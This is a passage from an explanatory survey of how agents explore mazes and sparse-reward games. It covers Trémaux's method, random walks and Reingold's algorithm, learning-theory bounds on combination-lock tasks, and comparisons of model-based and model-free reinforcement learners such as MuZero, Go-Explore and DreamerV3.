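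With these two numbers, the robot can find the westernmost of each obstacle's southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner to the next obstacle. These imaginary walls join all the obstacles to the outer boundary, so wall-following works again, and the robot can cover every square by zigzagging between the walls. The memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. LaValle points out that the robot is certain to find the goal even though, at the end, "it does not even have a map". The robot knows its latitude but has no record of which squares exist or how they connect.

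### Leaving marks

Counting turns works because the maze is flat. If stairs and bridges let corridors pass over one another, four right turns need not close a loop. A method from the nineteenth-century French author Charles Pierre Trémaux works in any building where the agent can walk each corridor in both directions and mark the floor.

The agent marks both ends of a corridor each time it walks through. If a new corridor brings it to a junction that already has marks, it turns back. Otherwise it takes an unmarked corridor, or one with a single mark if none are unmarked. It never enters a corridor that has two marks. Computer scientists call this *depth-first search*, because the agent goes as far as it can before it backs up.

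Consider a maze with 1,000 junctions, each joining three corridors. Every corridor has two ends, so there are 1,000 × 3/2 = 1,500 corridors. A complete search crosses each corridor twice, once in each direction, so it takes 3,000 moves and ends where it started. The agent can stop sooner if it finds the exit.

A map would not have helped much with this search. The exit could be at the last junction the agent tries, and reaching all 1,000 junctions takes at least 999 moves however good the agent's memory is. So in the worst case, an agent that builds a map as it goes can be at most three times as fast as one that uses marks. It also has to store the map, which takes roughly 30,000 bits if it lists the three neighbours of every junction, since naming one of 1,000 junctions takes ten bits.

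A map is far more useful when the agent has to go through the maze again. In Micromouse contests, small robots race to the centre of a maze they have never seen. They map the maze as they explore it, usually keep exploring after they find the centre, and then run the best route at full speed.

### Walking at random

An agent that can't leave marks can still choose a passage at random at each junction. Romas Aleliunas and colleagues proved in 1979 that such a random walk visits every junction of any connected maze in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the maze's size.

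The bound for the maze with 1,000 junctions comes from counting crossings. The maze has 1,500 corridors and so 3,000 possible crossings, one in each direction per corridor. In the long run, a random walk makes each crossing equally often, so it repeats any particular one every 3,000 moves on average. Before repeating a crossing, it must return to the junction where that crossing began, so a round trip between any two neighbouring junctions takes at most 3,000 moves on average. Some set of 999 corridors links all the junctions. Following each of these corridors once in each direction takes 999 such round trips, so the walk visits every junction within 999 × 3,000 = 2,997,000 moves on average.

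Many mazes are much easier than this bound suggests. Jonasson and Schramm (2000), in *On the cover time of planar graphs*, cite a lower limit of about n log n moves for any maze with n junctions, or roughly 6,900 here. They prove that mazes that can be drawn flat without passages crossing have a higher lower limit, proportional to n(log n)².

But other mazes of this size are much harder for a random walk. Suppose the 1,000 junctions form a ladder with 500 rungs, with an extra corridor beside each end rung so that every junction still has three corridors. Between the ends, the walker is equally likely to move either way along the ladder, so it keeps undoing its own progress. It takes about 375,000 moves on average to get from one end to the other. That is an eighth of the bound, but over a hundred times as many moves as a complete search with marks needs.

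### A list of turns that works in every maze

A random walk needs almost no memory, but it relies on random choices. Reingold (2008) showed in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space* that the randomness is unnecessary. His deterministic method also takes a polynomial number of steps, and its memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of junctions. In *On expander graphs and connectivity in small space*, he describes this memory as comparable to the amount needed to store the name of a single junction. A name takes ten bits in a maze with 1,000 junctions and twenty bits in one with a million.

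Reingold's algorithm searches a better-connected version of the maze. It adds a shortcut for every short path, which brings distant junctions closer together but gives each junction too many exits. It then reduces the number of exits while losing little of the improvement. After a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the maze's size, every junction is only a few steps from every other, and the algorithm can try all the short routes in turn. It works out each step in the improved maze from steps in the real one instead of storing the improved maze, and each round adds only a fixed amount of memory to that calculation.

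The method also produces a fixed list of instructions such as "take the next door after the one you came in by". A single list works for every maze up to a given size, from any starting point and however the doors are numbered, so it can be written before the maze exists. For example, one sequence of 29 moves solves all 3,828 solvable mazes on a four-by-four grid. An agent following this sequence doesn't need to observe the maze and has to remember only how far down the list it has got. *The Simultaneous Maze Solving Problem* connects such sequences with the universal ones that Aleliunas and colleagues studied.

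Reingold's result shows that a map is unnecessary in principle, but a polynomial number of steps can still be enormous. If the number of steps grew as the tenth power of the number of junctions, the list for 1,000 junctions would have 10³⁰ entries.

### How memory trades against moves

In 1978, Lothar Budach published a proof that no deterministic agent with a fixed amount of memory (a finite automaton) can search every maze. Blum and Kozen's robot avoids this limit because its latitude counter can grow with the maze.

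*Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc, 2007) shows how large the maze needs to be. The robot has k states and learns only which door it just came in by. If every corridor has the same door number at both ends, the robot learns nothing new on arrival, so it is repeating a fixed pattern after at most 3k + 1 moves. Fraigniaud and his co-authors build a flat maze with three corridors at each junction and loops of every length from 3 to 3k. For any given robot, they can number the doors and choose the starting point so that this pattern keeps it near one loop and away from the dead ends hanging off the maze.

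For a deterministic robot with k states, there is a maze with on the order of k³ junctions that it cannot solve. A robot with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so it can fail in a maze with roughly a billion junctions. The number of bits a deterministic agent needs must therefore grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the maze's size, and Reingold's method matches that bound up to a constant factor. A coin-tossing robot with a single state has no such limit, because it never settles into a pattern.

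A range of algorithms fall between the random walk and depth-first search in their use of memory and time. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Undirected Graph Traversal by Graph Automata* (Beame, Borodin and colleagues, 1996) describes a method in which the agent puts landmarks at random junctions, then explores at random between them. Doubling the memory halves the time, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that, in a model where landmarks stay where the agent put them, searching in linear time requires memory that grows linearly with the size of the maze.

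Their proof concerns agents that must establish that no route to the goal exists. This is harder than finding a route, which a lucky guesser can do with no memory. The result therefore doesn't strictly apply to a player who knows the level has a solution. It still suggests that a fast and dependable search needs a record about as large as the maze, though not necessarily a map.

### Whether the marks are a map

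The marks that Trémaux's agent leaves on the floor are memory, and to that extent one could object that the agent does have a map. *Learning Policies with External Memory* likewise treats changes that an agent makes to its surroundings as a place to store what it can't keep inside. An agent without marks or any other memory could not do what Trémaux's agent does.

But the marks contain much less information than a map. Each of the 1,500 corridors has zero, one or two marks at each end, which comes to fewer than 2,400 bits. The marks record how often the agent has used a corridor, but not which junction is at the other end. During the search, the corridors with a single mark do form one route back to the start. When the search is complete, the agent has been down every corridor and each has two marks, so the marks no longer contain any information about the maze's layout.

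If every junction looks different, the agent can keep its marks in its own memory, as some agents do for the screens they reach in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. It then stores a list of places and the exits it has tried from each. The list is a map only if it also records where each exit led, which Trémaux's rules don't require.

### Which conditions games break

A more serious objection is that these methods work only in mazes with certain properties. The agent has to recognise the exit, or the search has to end when it gets there. In most games the score goes up or the next level begins at that point, so the agent doesn't need a description of the goal in advance. The methods can fail when reaching the right place isn't enough, for example if the player has to press a button in front of a wall that looks like any other. A random walker will occasionally press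 it in the right place, but a wall-follower that never presses anything will walk past.

Many games don't let players mark the floor, but some offer a substitute. In *Colossal Cave Adventure*, a text game from the 1970s, players drop objects in identical rooms to tell them apart. In *The Power of a Pebble*, Bender, Fernández and colleagues (1998) studied a robot that must map a maze of one-way corridors with unlabelled junctions. They note that the robot has "no hope of succeeding" without some way to tell junctions apart, and they give it a pebble to drop and pick up.

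One-way moves are the hardest case for these algorithms. Trémaux's agent has to back out of corridors, and the argument that limits a random walk to 3 million moves assumes that the agent can travel each corridor in both directions. Beame and colleagues write that few researchers believe a deterministic method can search one-way mazes with little memory in polynomial time.

Suppose 20 identical rooms form a line and each has two doors. One door leads to the next room, and the other drops the player down a chute to the first. A player who picks doors at random has to choose correctly 20 times in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million, moves on average. A player who counts rooms and remembers which door worked in each needs at most 230 moves. The list of working doors takes only 20 bits. It could count as a small map, because the player could work out from it where both doors in every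 room lead, but the player uses it only to look up which door to take. Memory greatly shortens the search here, but whether the player needs a model is still open.

Some moves can't be undone. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost if the box belonged somewhere else. Unless the player can restart, a random walk no longer reaches the goal with probability one, even with unlimited moves. Predicting that a push will trap the box would then prevent a loss as well as save time. A player with unlimited restarts can still learn from losing.

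Games also break a condition of these algorithms, because the agent often has to search much more than the rooms of the building. If a building has 1,000 rooms and 20 switches that open and close doors, each arrangement of the switches is in effect a different maze. There are 1,000 × 2²⁰ combinations of room and switch settings, about a billion. A mark on the floor shows that the agent has been in a room, but not how the switches were set at the time. Depth-first search over all the combinations would take billions of moves, and a random walk could take far longer. The agent has no grounds for skipping any combination until it learns something about the switches, and once it knows which switch works which door, it can ignore most combinations.

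## What rare and delayed rewards demand of a learner, in theory

A wall-follower can rely on its rule from the first step because someone has proved that the rule leads out, but a learner has to find its own rule. In the game with the key and the locked door, the learner's only evidence about which rules are good is a score that may stay at zero for an hour. The amount of experience it needs to find a good rule depends heavily on the game, partly because "sparse reward" covers three separate difficulties.

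*Exploration* is the problem of reaching a reward at all. If a game gives a point only for going through a locked door, everything the player tries scores the same until it first gets through. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which moves earned the reward. If the door opens after 400 moves, picking up the key helped to earn the point, and most of the wandering didn't. *Memory* can be a problem even for a player that has learned that the key opens the door, because it may find the key long after it passed the door and have to recall where the door was. These problems can occur separately. In a T-maze where a sign at the start shows which way to turn, an agent that guesses is right half the time, so finding a reward is easy but remembering the sign is hard.

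### A lock with visible steps

Theorists often study exploration with a *combination lock*. Such a lock might have two buttons and open after 20 correct presses in a row, with a wrong press returning the agent to the start. This has the same structure as the line of rooms with chutes, except that a display shows which step the agent has reached.

As in those rooms, random pressing takes 2,097,150 presses on average, while an agent that records which presses failed and replays those that worked needs at most 230. At each of the 20 steps, it makes at most one wrong press before finding the correct one, for a total of at most 40 presses. After a mistake at step k, it must also repeat the k − 1 steps before it, which adds at most 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 presses. If its first guess at each step is right half the time, it needs 125 presses on average.

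A common kind of model-free learner does no better than random pressing here. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the lock opens, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) prove that such a learner's losses can grow at least as fast as A^(H/2), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an attempt.

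But the learner fails because of how it explores, not because it lacks a model. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) proved this in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a variant called Delayed Q-learning. It starts every estimate at the highest possible value, as if each untried press led to endless reward, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. After trying an action in a state a set number of times, it averages the results, counting both the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. It then lowers the estimate to that average plus a small bonus, provided the drop is large enough. A press that keeps sending the agent back to the start therefore loses value, and the agent tries the other button.

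Strehl and colleagues proved that this learner acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors and holding the required accuracy and time horizon fixed, that number grows in proportion to SA, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Earlier learners with such bounds were all model-based, and the best of their bounds grew as S²A. In a building with 1,000 rooms and four moves, SA is 4,000 and S²A is 4 million. The result holds only if the number of states is finite and the agent always sees which state it is in.

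Jin and colleagues compared learners by *regret*, the total reward lost relative to the best policy. They gave Q-learning a bonus for each action that shrinks as the agent repeats it. After T steps, its regret is at most on the order of √(H³SAT), where H is the number of steps per attempt, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The best model-based learners achieve √(H²SAT), which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors. With 20 steps per attempt, the bound for Q-learning, which is model-free, is √20, or about 4.5, times as large.

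These guarantees describe how the experience a learner needs grows with the size of the problem, and they are very loose for small problems. Strehl and colleagues' bound contains the eighth power of the time horizon. For a horizon of 20 steps, that factor alone is 25.6 billion, far more than the 2 million presses an agent pressing at random needs on average. But doubling the length of the lock multiplies the bound by about 2⁹ = 512 and the random agent's average by about a million.

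### A lock that gives nothing away

Now suppose someone covers the display. The agent makes 20 presses, sees the same blank screen after each, and learns only at the end whether the lock has opened. A wrong press still resets the mechanism, so exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences works. A failed attempt rules out only the sequence the agent tried.

If the code was chosen at random, every learner will try about half the sequences on average, or 524,000. Keeping a record only prevents repeats, which halves the average number of attempts, whereas with a visible display it cut the number of presses by a factor of more than 9,000. A model doesn't help either, because even an agent that knew everything about the lock except its code would correctly predict that all untried sequences are equally likely to work.

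Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford proved a general result of this kind in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016). In some tasks with K actions and H steps, any learner needs on the order of K^H/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy with a probability above two-thirds. These tasks have deterministic rules. They have only 2H hidden states, because at each step the agent is either still on the right sequence or already off it. A complete model of the 20-step lock therefore has just 40 states. The bound holds even if the learner only has to match the best policy that reacts to the current observation alone, so the difficulty doesn't come from a need for memory.

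In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved a similar lower bound of order A^(H−1) for tasks with only a few hidden states and observations.

### Delay without silence

Learning from a single result at the end of an attempt is much easier when the result gives partial credit. Suppose the lock displays the number of correct presses after each attempt. The agent can make one attempt and then repeat it 20 times, changing a different press each time. Each change raises or lowers the count by one, so the agent knows the code after 21 attempts.

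*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a noisier task in which the result is all or nothing but its probability depends on the total reward earned. In such a lock, an agent with k correct presses might win with probability k/20. If the other presses are random, getting one particular press right raises the chance of winning from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. About 3,600 random attempts are then enough to identify all 20 correct presses with a probability of about 97 per cent. The agent can assign credit without a model, just by tallying how often it won with each button at each step, and it needs thousands of attempts instead of half a million.

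*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model-free algorithm that learns from the total reward for each attempt. It also identifies tasks in which learning from that total is fundamentally harder than learning from a reward at every step.

### How much the observations must reveal

Planning in an arbitrary POMDP is intractable even for an agent with a perfect model, and learning one can take exponentially many attempts. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers have therefore concentrated on tasks whose observations contain enough information to at least roughly recover the hidden state.

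Adding a lamp to the silent lock illustrates what "enough" can mean. Suppose that after each press the lamp lights with probability ½ + β if every press so far was correct, and ½ − β otherwise. The lamp reveals every mistake immediately when β is ½ and gives no information when β is 0. If β is 0.1, the agent can test a button by making 225 attempts, each time entering the presses it already knows and then that button, and checking whether the lamp lights more than half the time. Learning all 20 steps this way takes 4,500 attempts, with less than a 3 per cent chance of any error. If β is 0.01, the same method takes 450,000 attempts in total, hardly fewer than a blind search.

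Liu, Chung and colleagues generalized this idea in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022). They call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if any two different mixtures of hidden states produce distributions of observations that differ by at least a margin α. For the lamp, α is 2β. Jin and colleagues showed in 2020 that learning takes only polynomially many attempts if α is above zero and there are at least as many observations as hidden states. Liu and colleagues extended the result to tasks with more hidden states than observations, in which the agent may need m observations in a row to tell the mixtures apart.

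The number of attempts needed includes a factor that grows with Aᵐ, so a lock that gives no feedback for 20 presses still takes on the order of 2²⁰ attempts. A smaller margin also requires more attempts. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that the number has to grow as 1/α², which matches the lamp, where a β one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many attempts.

A building with identical rooms fails the condition for single observations, but it may meet the condition for several, for example if only one of two such rooms has a staircase two doors to the north. The player may also be able to seek out the missing information. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies tasks in which the agent can choose to measure the state. If there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the part the agent observes, learning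 again takes polynomially many attempts. This gives some support to Brooks's preference for consulting the world over storing a picture of it, when the agent can do so.

The main positive results come from learners that use models. In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent looks for models that fit its observations well, acts on the most promising one, and corrects it using what happens next. The 2020 method estimates the probabilities of sequences of observations. These results show that a model is sufficient for efficient learning in such tasks, but they don't show that a model-free learner would fail.

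A method that needs few attempts can still be slow to compute, because the search for a promising model can take exponential time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) presents an algorithm that avoids this search under a closely related condition called *observability*, which requires well-separated distributions over hidden states to produce well-separated distributions over observations. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that can mean about 10³⁰ operations, far too many to be practical.

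Observability also limits how much an agent needs to remember. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) restates a result that a window of recent actions and observations is enough to approximate the belief state, and that the window's length grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. An agent could therefore act on that window alone and forget everything earlier. This weakens the claim that hidden state calls for a map, since in some provably learnable games the distant past hardly matters.

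Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, weakened the condition further, requiring only that someone could guess the hidden state from the current observation with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. If no more than three states ever look alike, a random guess among them gives ρ = ⅓. But their result applies to planning by an agent that already has a correct model. The silent lock meets their condition with ρ = ½, because there are only two possibilities at each step. An agent with the correct model opens the lock on the first attempt, but learning that model takes half a million attempts on average.

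### When a model is exponentially cheaper

In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) constructed tasks in which model-free learners, as they define them, need exponentially more attempts than model-based ones. The tasks work like a lock with a 20-press code. After the last press, a display shows the whole sequence with every wrong press marked, and the agent earns a point only if there are no marks. An agent that knows what the marks mean can work out the code from one failed attempt.

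Sun and colleagues' model-free learner can't use the marks. By definition, it has access to the display only through the values that a given set of functions assigns to it. In their main result, the set contains the optimal value function for each possible code. All these functions assign 1 to a display without marks and 0 to any other display, so the learner can't tell one mistake from nineteen and is no better off than with the silent lock.

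This result depends on what each learner starts with. The model-based learner starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which generally requires more prior knowledge than a set of value functions that includes the right one. The model-free learner also needs only a few attempts if it has enough value functions for other rewards, such as a point for having no mark on the third press, because it can use them to reconstruct the display. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent has to be good at many different goals before its choices reveal a model. If there are few enough states to list in a table, Sun and colleagues' definition doesn't restrict the learner, which is consistent with the success of Delayed Q-learning.

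The lower bound doesn't directly apply to a neural network that reads the raw display, because such a network can use the marks. But if the network learns only from reward, every failed attempt gives it the same training signal of zero, whichever presses have marks. A network that learns to predict the display gets 20 bits of useful information from the same attempt. This is a good reason to expect models to help in games where failures are informative and rewards are rare.

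Models can also help by dividing a large task into parts. A building with 20 switches has 2²⁰ possible settings, and the learner can flip any of the 20 switches in each, so a table of actions has about 21 million entries. Without other knowledge, a learner has to try almost all of them. If each switch changes only its own setting, a model that treats the switches separately needs 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 entries, one for each combination of switch, position and action. Sun and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns efficiently in all *factored* tasks, where each part of the state depends on only a few others. However, they assume that the learner knows in advance which parts can affect which, and a player in an unfamiliar game usually has to learn this too.

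### The third and fourth premises

The third premise of the argument for world models, that an agent can't learn step by step from rare rewards which information to carry, is true until the first reward arrives. In a long combination-lock task, an agent that explores at random may never get one, so a learner needs to direct its exploration and keep some record of what it has tried. Once rewards start to arrive, even one noisy result per attempt can be enough to sort useful actions from useless ones, if partly correct attempts do better than others.

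The fourth premise, that only a model can fill the gap, is false in general. If the agent can recognise a manageable number of states, a table of optimistic estimates is enough. If nothing distinguishes one failure from another, the agent has to search whether or not it builds a model. The premise is much more plausible for games with a huge number of situations made from a few parts, especially if failed attempts show how those parts behave. A model-free learner might still do well in such a game if its network learns the same regularities from reward, but the theorems don't establish how often that happens.

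## Learners with and without a model in games with rare rewards

Experiments can determine how much a model helps a neural network that learns to play video games from the screen, which Sun and colleagues' lower bound doesn't. But two published learners rarely differ only in whether they have a model.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The amount of experience matters most. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first learner to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set of Atari games. The agent took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) improved the way this agent learns, and the new version passed the same mark in 390 million frames, or 75 days. Neither agent has a model, so a hundredfold gap between a model-based and a model-free learner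 may have nothing to do with the model.

Performance also depends on the rest of the learner. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tests several exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, on the same strong base agent. Every bonus did better than in its original publication, mostly because the earlier tests used weaker base agents. One of the older bonuses did as well as the recent ones.

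The learners should also have the same amount of computing, network size and hints about the game, and they should take the same test. Some researchers use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action so that the agent can't win by memorising a sequence of button presses. Others only vary the number of idle frames at the start, which is an easier test.

### What MuZero's model predicts

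The best-known model-based player of Atari games is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts. The first turns the last 32 frames and actions into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third predicts an internal state's value, meaning the future reward, and a probability for each action.

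To choose a move in an Atari game, MuZero simulates 50 sequences of actions with these parts, favouring actions that look valuable or that it has rarely tried in the search. It then picks its move according to how often the search tried each first action. In training, it makes predictions for five steps ahead and corrects them against the rewards it received, the value it later estimated and the action probabilities its search produced. The internal state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

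MuZero's model doesn't have to learn details that don't affect the score. After 20 billion frames of training per game, MuZero beat R2D2, the best model-free learner of the time, on 42 of 57 Atari games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran a fairly well-controlled comparison on Ms. Pac-Man. They kept network size and the amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search. This version learned more slowly and ended at about R2D2's level. In the full evaluation, R2D2 scored 42,282 and MuZero 243,401. But Ms. Pac-Man shows the whole maze and gives points every few steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model helps when rewards are rare.

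Montezuma's Revenge is a better test. The player guides an explorer through underground rooms, 24 of them in the first level, and sees only one at a time. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that the game also has hidden state, because the screen shows how many keys the player holds but not where they came from or which doors the player has already opened.

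MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Two model-free learners scored higher, R2D2 with 2,061 after 37.5 billion frames and Ape-X with 2,500 after 22.8 billion. Human testers averaged 4,753. MuZero also scored zero on Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards, and 0.4 on Venture, where R2D2 scored 1,971.

Schrittwieser and colleagues don't explain these failures, but MuZero's training objective suggests a reason. Until the agent finds a reward, every reward it has to predict is zero, and so is the correct value of every situation it has seen. A model that always predicts zero makes no errors on either, even if it contains no information about ladders, doors or keys. MuZero's model is therefore likely to be least informative before the first reward, when the agent most needs it to find its way.

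This can't be the whole explanation. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. If MuZero had kept acting at random for 20 billion frames, it would have picked up the key many times. MuZero also had no exploration bonus, so the result shows that a learner can have a model and still explore badly. A model trained to predict the screen might do much better in an agent with an incentive to explore.

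### Rewarding what is new

Burda and colleagues' own agent, which has no model, passed the human average on Montezuma's Revenge. Its exploration bonus comes from two networks that both look at the current screen x. The first network, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, learns to imitate the first on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the size of the remaining error:

bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

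f̂ imitates well on familiar screens and poorly on new ones, so the agent earns a larger bonus for going somewhere new. The learner is still model-free, because f̂ makes predictions about the current screen and not about the consequences of an action. After about 2 billion frames, the learner averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without the bonus. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

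The bonus gives an agent frequent rewards in a game whose own rewards are rare. Agents can score points even when they learn from the bonus alone. In one such setting, four of the five runs each had a best episode of 6,700 points, because reaching new rooms required finding keys and opening doors.

Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a model. They trained the second network to predict features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and rewarded the agent for errors in this prediction. Agents with this bonus scored only 400 points, far fewer than agents with the original bonus and the same type of policy network. They ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions make it impossible to predict whether an agent at the boundary will cross on its next step, so the prediction error there never goes away. Burda and colleagues used this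 model only to reward exploration and didn't test it for planning, where it might have been useful.

Planning seems particularly valuable for one problem in the first level. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues report that their agent only rarely stumbles on this strategy. A player that knew keys disappear when used could work it out by counting keys and doors.

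Agent57 combines a similar bonus with a second one that depends on the current episode. The agent compares each screen with a memory of those it has already seen in the episode, and the second bonus is small when the screen is a repeat. Like Trémaux's marks on the floor, this memory records where the agent has been but not how the places connect. The agent trains 32 policies that give the combined bonus different weights and discount future rewards at different rates, and a controller chooses among them according to their recent scores.

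Agent57 and its faster successor both beat the human benchmark on every game in the set, including Montezuma's Revenge. The successor used less than 2 per cent of the experience that MuZero had when it scored zero on that game. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that many earlier model-free agents also did badly on games with rare rewards, so the difference in results seems to come mainly from how the agents explore.

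### Saving the game and going back

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), who introduced Go-Explore, thought that earlier agents failed at exploration because they forgot how to get back to promising places, or took so many exploratory actions on the way back that they never arrived.

The version in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one *cell*. For each cell, it stores a saved copy of the game and the best sequence of actions that led there. It repeatedly picks a cell, favouring rarely visited ones, loads the saved game, takes 100 random actions and adds any new cells to the archive. On Montezuma's Revenge, this phase used 2 billion frames per run and found sequences that scored 24,758 points on average.

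These sequences would fail if anything in the game changed slightly. A second phase therefore trains a network with sticky actions, using sequences from ten exploration runs as examples. This phase took another 10 billion frames, for a total of about 30 billion. The final policy scored 43,791.

| Learner | Learned model | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes, for planning | 0 | 20 billion |
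| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | Yes, for the bonus only | 400 | About 2 billion |
| R2D2 | No | 2,061 | 37.5 billion |
| Burda and colleagues' learner without a bonus | No | 2,497 | About 2 billion |
| Ape-X | No | 2,500 | 22.8 billion |
| Random network distillation | No | 8,152 | About 2 billion |
| Go-Explore, cells from screen images | No, but it can load saved games | 43,791 | About 30 billion |

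MuZero, R2D2 and Ape-X played with idle frames at the start, which is easier than playing with sticky actions, as the other agents did. This difference therefore can't explain why MuZero scored lower.

Go-Explore doesn't learn a model, but its saved games partly substitute for one. An agent with a model can predict what would have happened if it had acted differently in an earlier situation. Go-Explore can load a saved game from that situation and try the other action, which avoids prediction error. In the 20-step lock with a visible display, saving at every step would reduce the most presses a careful player could need from 230 to 40, because the player would never have to repeat earlier steps after a mistake.

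However, an agent can't use a saved game to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried. After opening one door with a key, it can't predict whether a key will open the next. Returning to saved games also requires a simulator that can restore any earlier moment, which few players of unfamiliar games have.

Ecoffet and colleagues showed that Go-Explore can work without loading saved games. In this version, a network learns to return to a chosen cell by passing through the cells on a stored route, and it averaged 97,728 points. But the designers had defined the cells by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys, including the room where the player found each key. The screen doesn't show where keys came from, so the designers had supplied some of the hidden state. When they used the same kind of cells in the version that loads saved games, its score rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645,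 above the human world record of 1.2 million.

A simulated robot arm was a cleaner test of whether returning helps. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore explored for 20 million frames and, after further training, produced a reliable policy in 99 per cent of runs. Ecoffet and colleagues gave another learner the same cells and a bonus for visiting rare ones. It had found no rewards after 2 billion frames, apparently because it kept losing its grip on the object before it could explore further.

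These results show that an agent can do well with rare rewards and hidden state without learning a model. But Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every play, so a network's weights can gradually store a good route. An agent that faces a new world in each play can't rely on a stored route.

### New worlds in Minecraft and Craftax

In Minecraft, a player digs, builds and makes tools in a world that the game generates anew each time. Finding a diamond takes a long chain of tasks, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe and digging deep underground. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their agent DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in 100 million steps, without human examples. The model-free learners they tested for the same number of steps made progress towards a diamond but never found one.

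DreamerV3's model compresses what the agent sees into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and learns to redraw the screen from it. The agent trains its policy entirely on sequences the model generates. In ablations on a range of other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that learning to redraw the screen contributed more to performance than learning to predict rewards and values. This fits the suspicion that MuZero's model learned too little from Montezuma's Revenge because it was trained to predict only quantities tied to reward.

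Rewards in this experiment were more common than diamonds, because the agent received a point for each of twelve milestones on the way to one, starting with the first piece of wood. Hafner and colleagues also let it break blocks faster than an ordinary player can. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can reduce the experience an agent needs when rewards mark the steps toward a goal, but it doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do with a reward for the diamond alone.

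Its successor, Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned from recordings of people playing and practised inside its model without playing the game itself during training. It obtained diamonds in only a small fraction of its attempts. The people in the recordings had already done the exploring, so the result shows how much a model can help an agent learn from existing experience, but it doesn't show that a model helps an agent find a first reward.

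Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, allows a closer comparison. The agent sees only a small area around itself, enters a new world every episode, and can earn a reward for each of 22 achievements. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) first built a strong model-free learner and then added a world model to it. They trained their learners for a million steps and measured reward as a percentage of the maximum.

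| Player | Reward after 1 million steps |
|---|---|
| Dedieu and colleagues' first model-based learner | 31.93% |
| Earlier model-free learner without memory | 46.91% |
| DreamerV3 | 53.20% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' model-free learner | 55.49% |
| Human expert (not limited to a million steps) | 65.0% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' best model-based learner | 67.42% |

The first model-based learner did far worse than the model-free one, which also beat DreamerV3, so having a model wasn't enough. Much of the model-free learner's improvement over its predecessor came from combining a larger network with a small memory state. Enlarging the network alone made the results worse. Dedieu and colleagues found it crucial to keep the memory small, so that it held only the relevant facts that the agent could no longer see.

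The model-based learner improved in several steps. Its model is a Transformer that predicts the next image as a set of *tokens*, or entries from a list of image patterns. Each image consists of 81 square patches, and giving each patch its own token raised the reward from 43.36 to 58.92 per cent. Keeping a fixed pattern for each token raised it to 64.96 per cent. These changes suit a game drawn on a grid, so some of the final advantage comes from the designers' knowledge of how the images are made.

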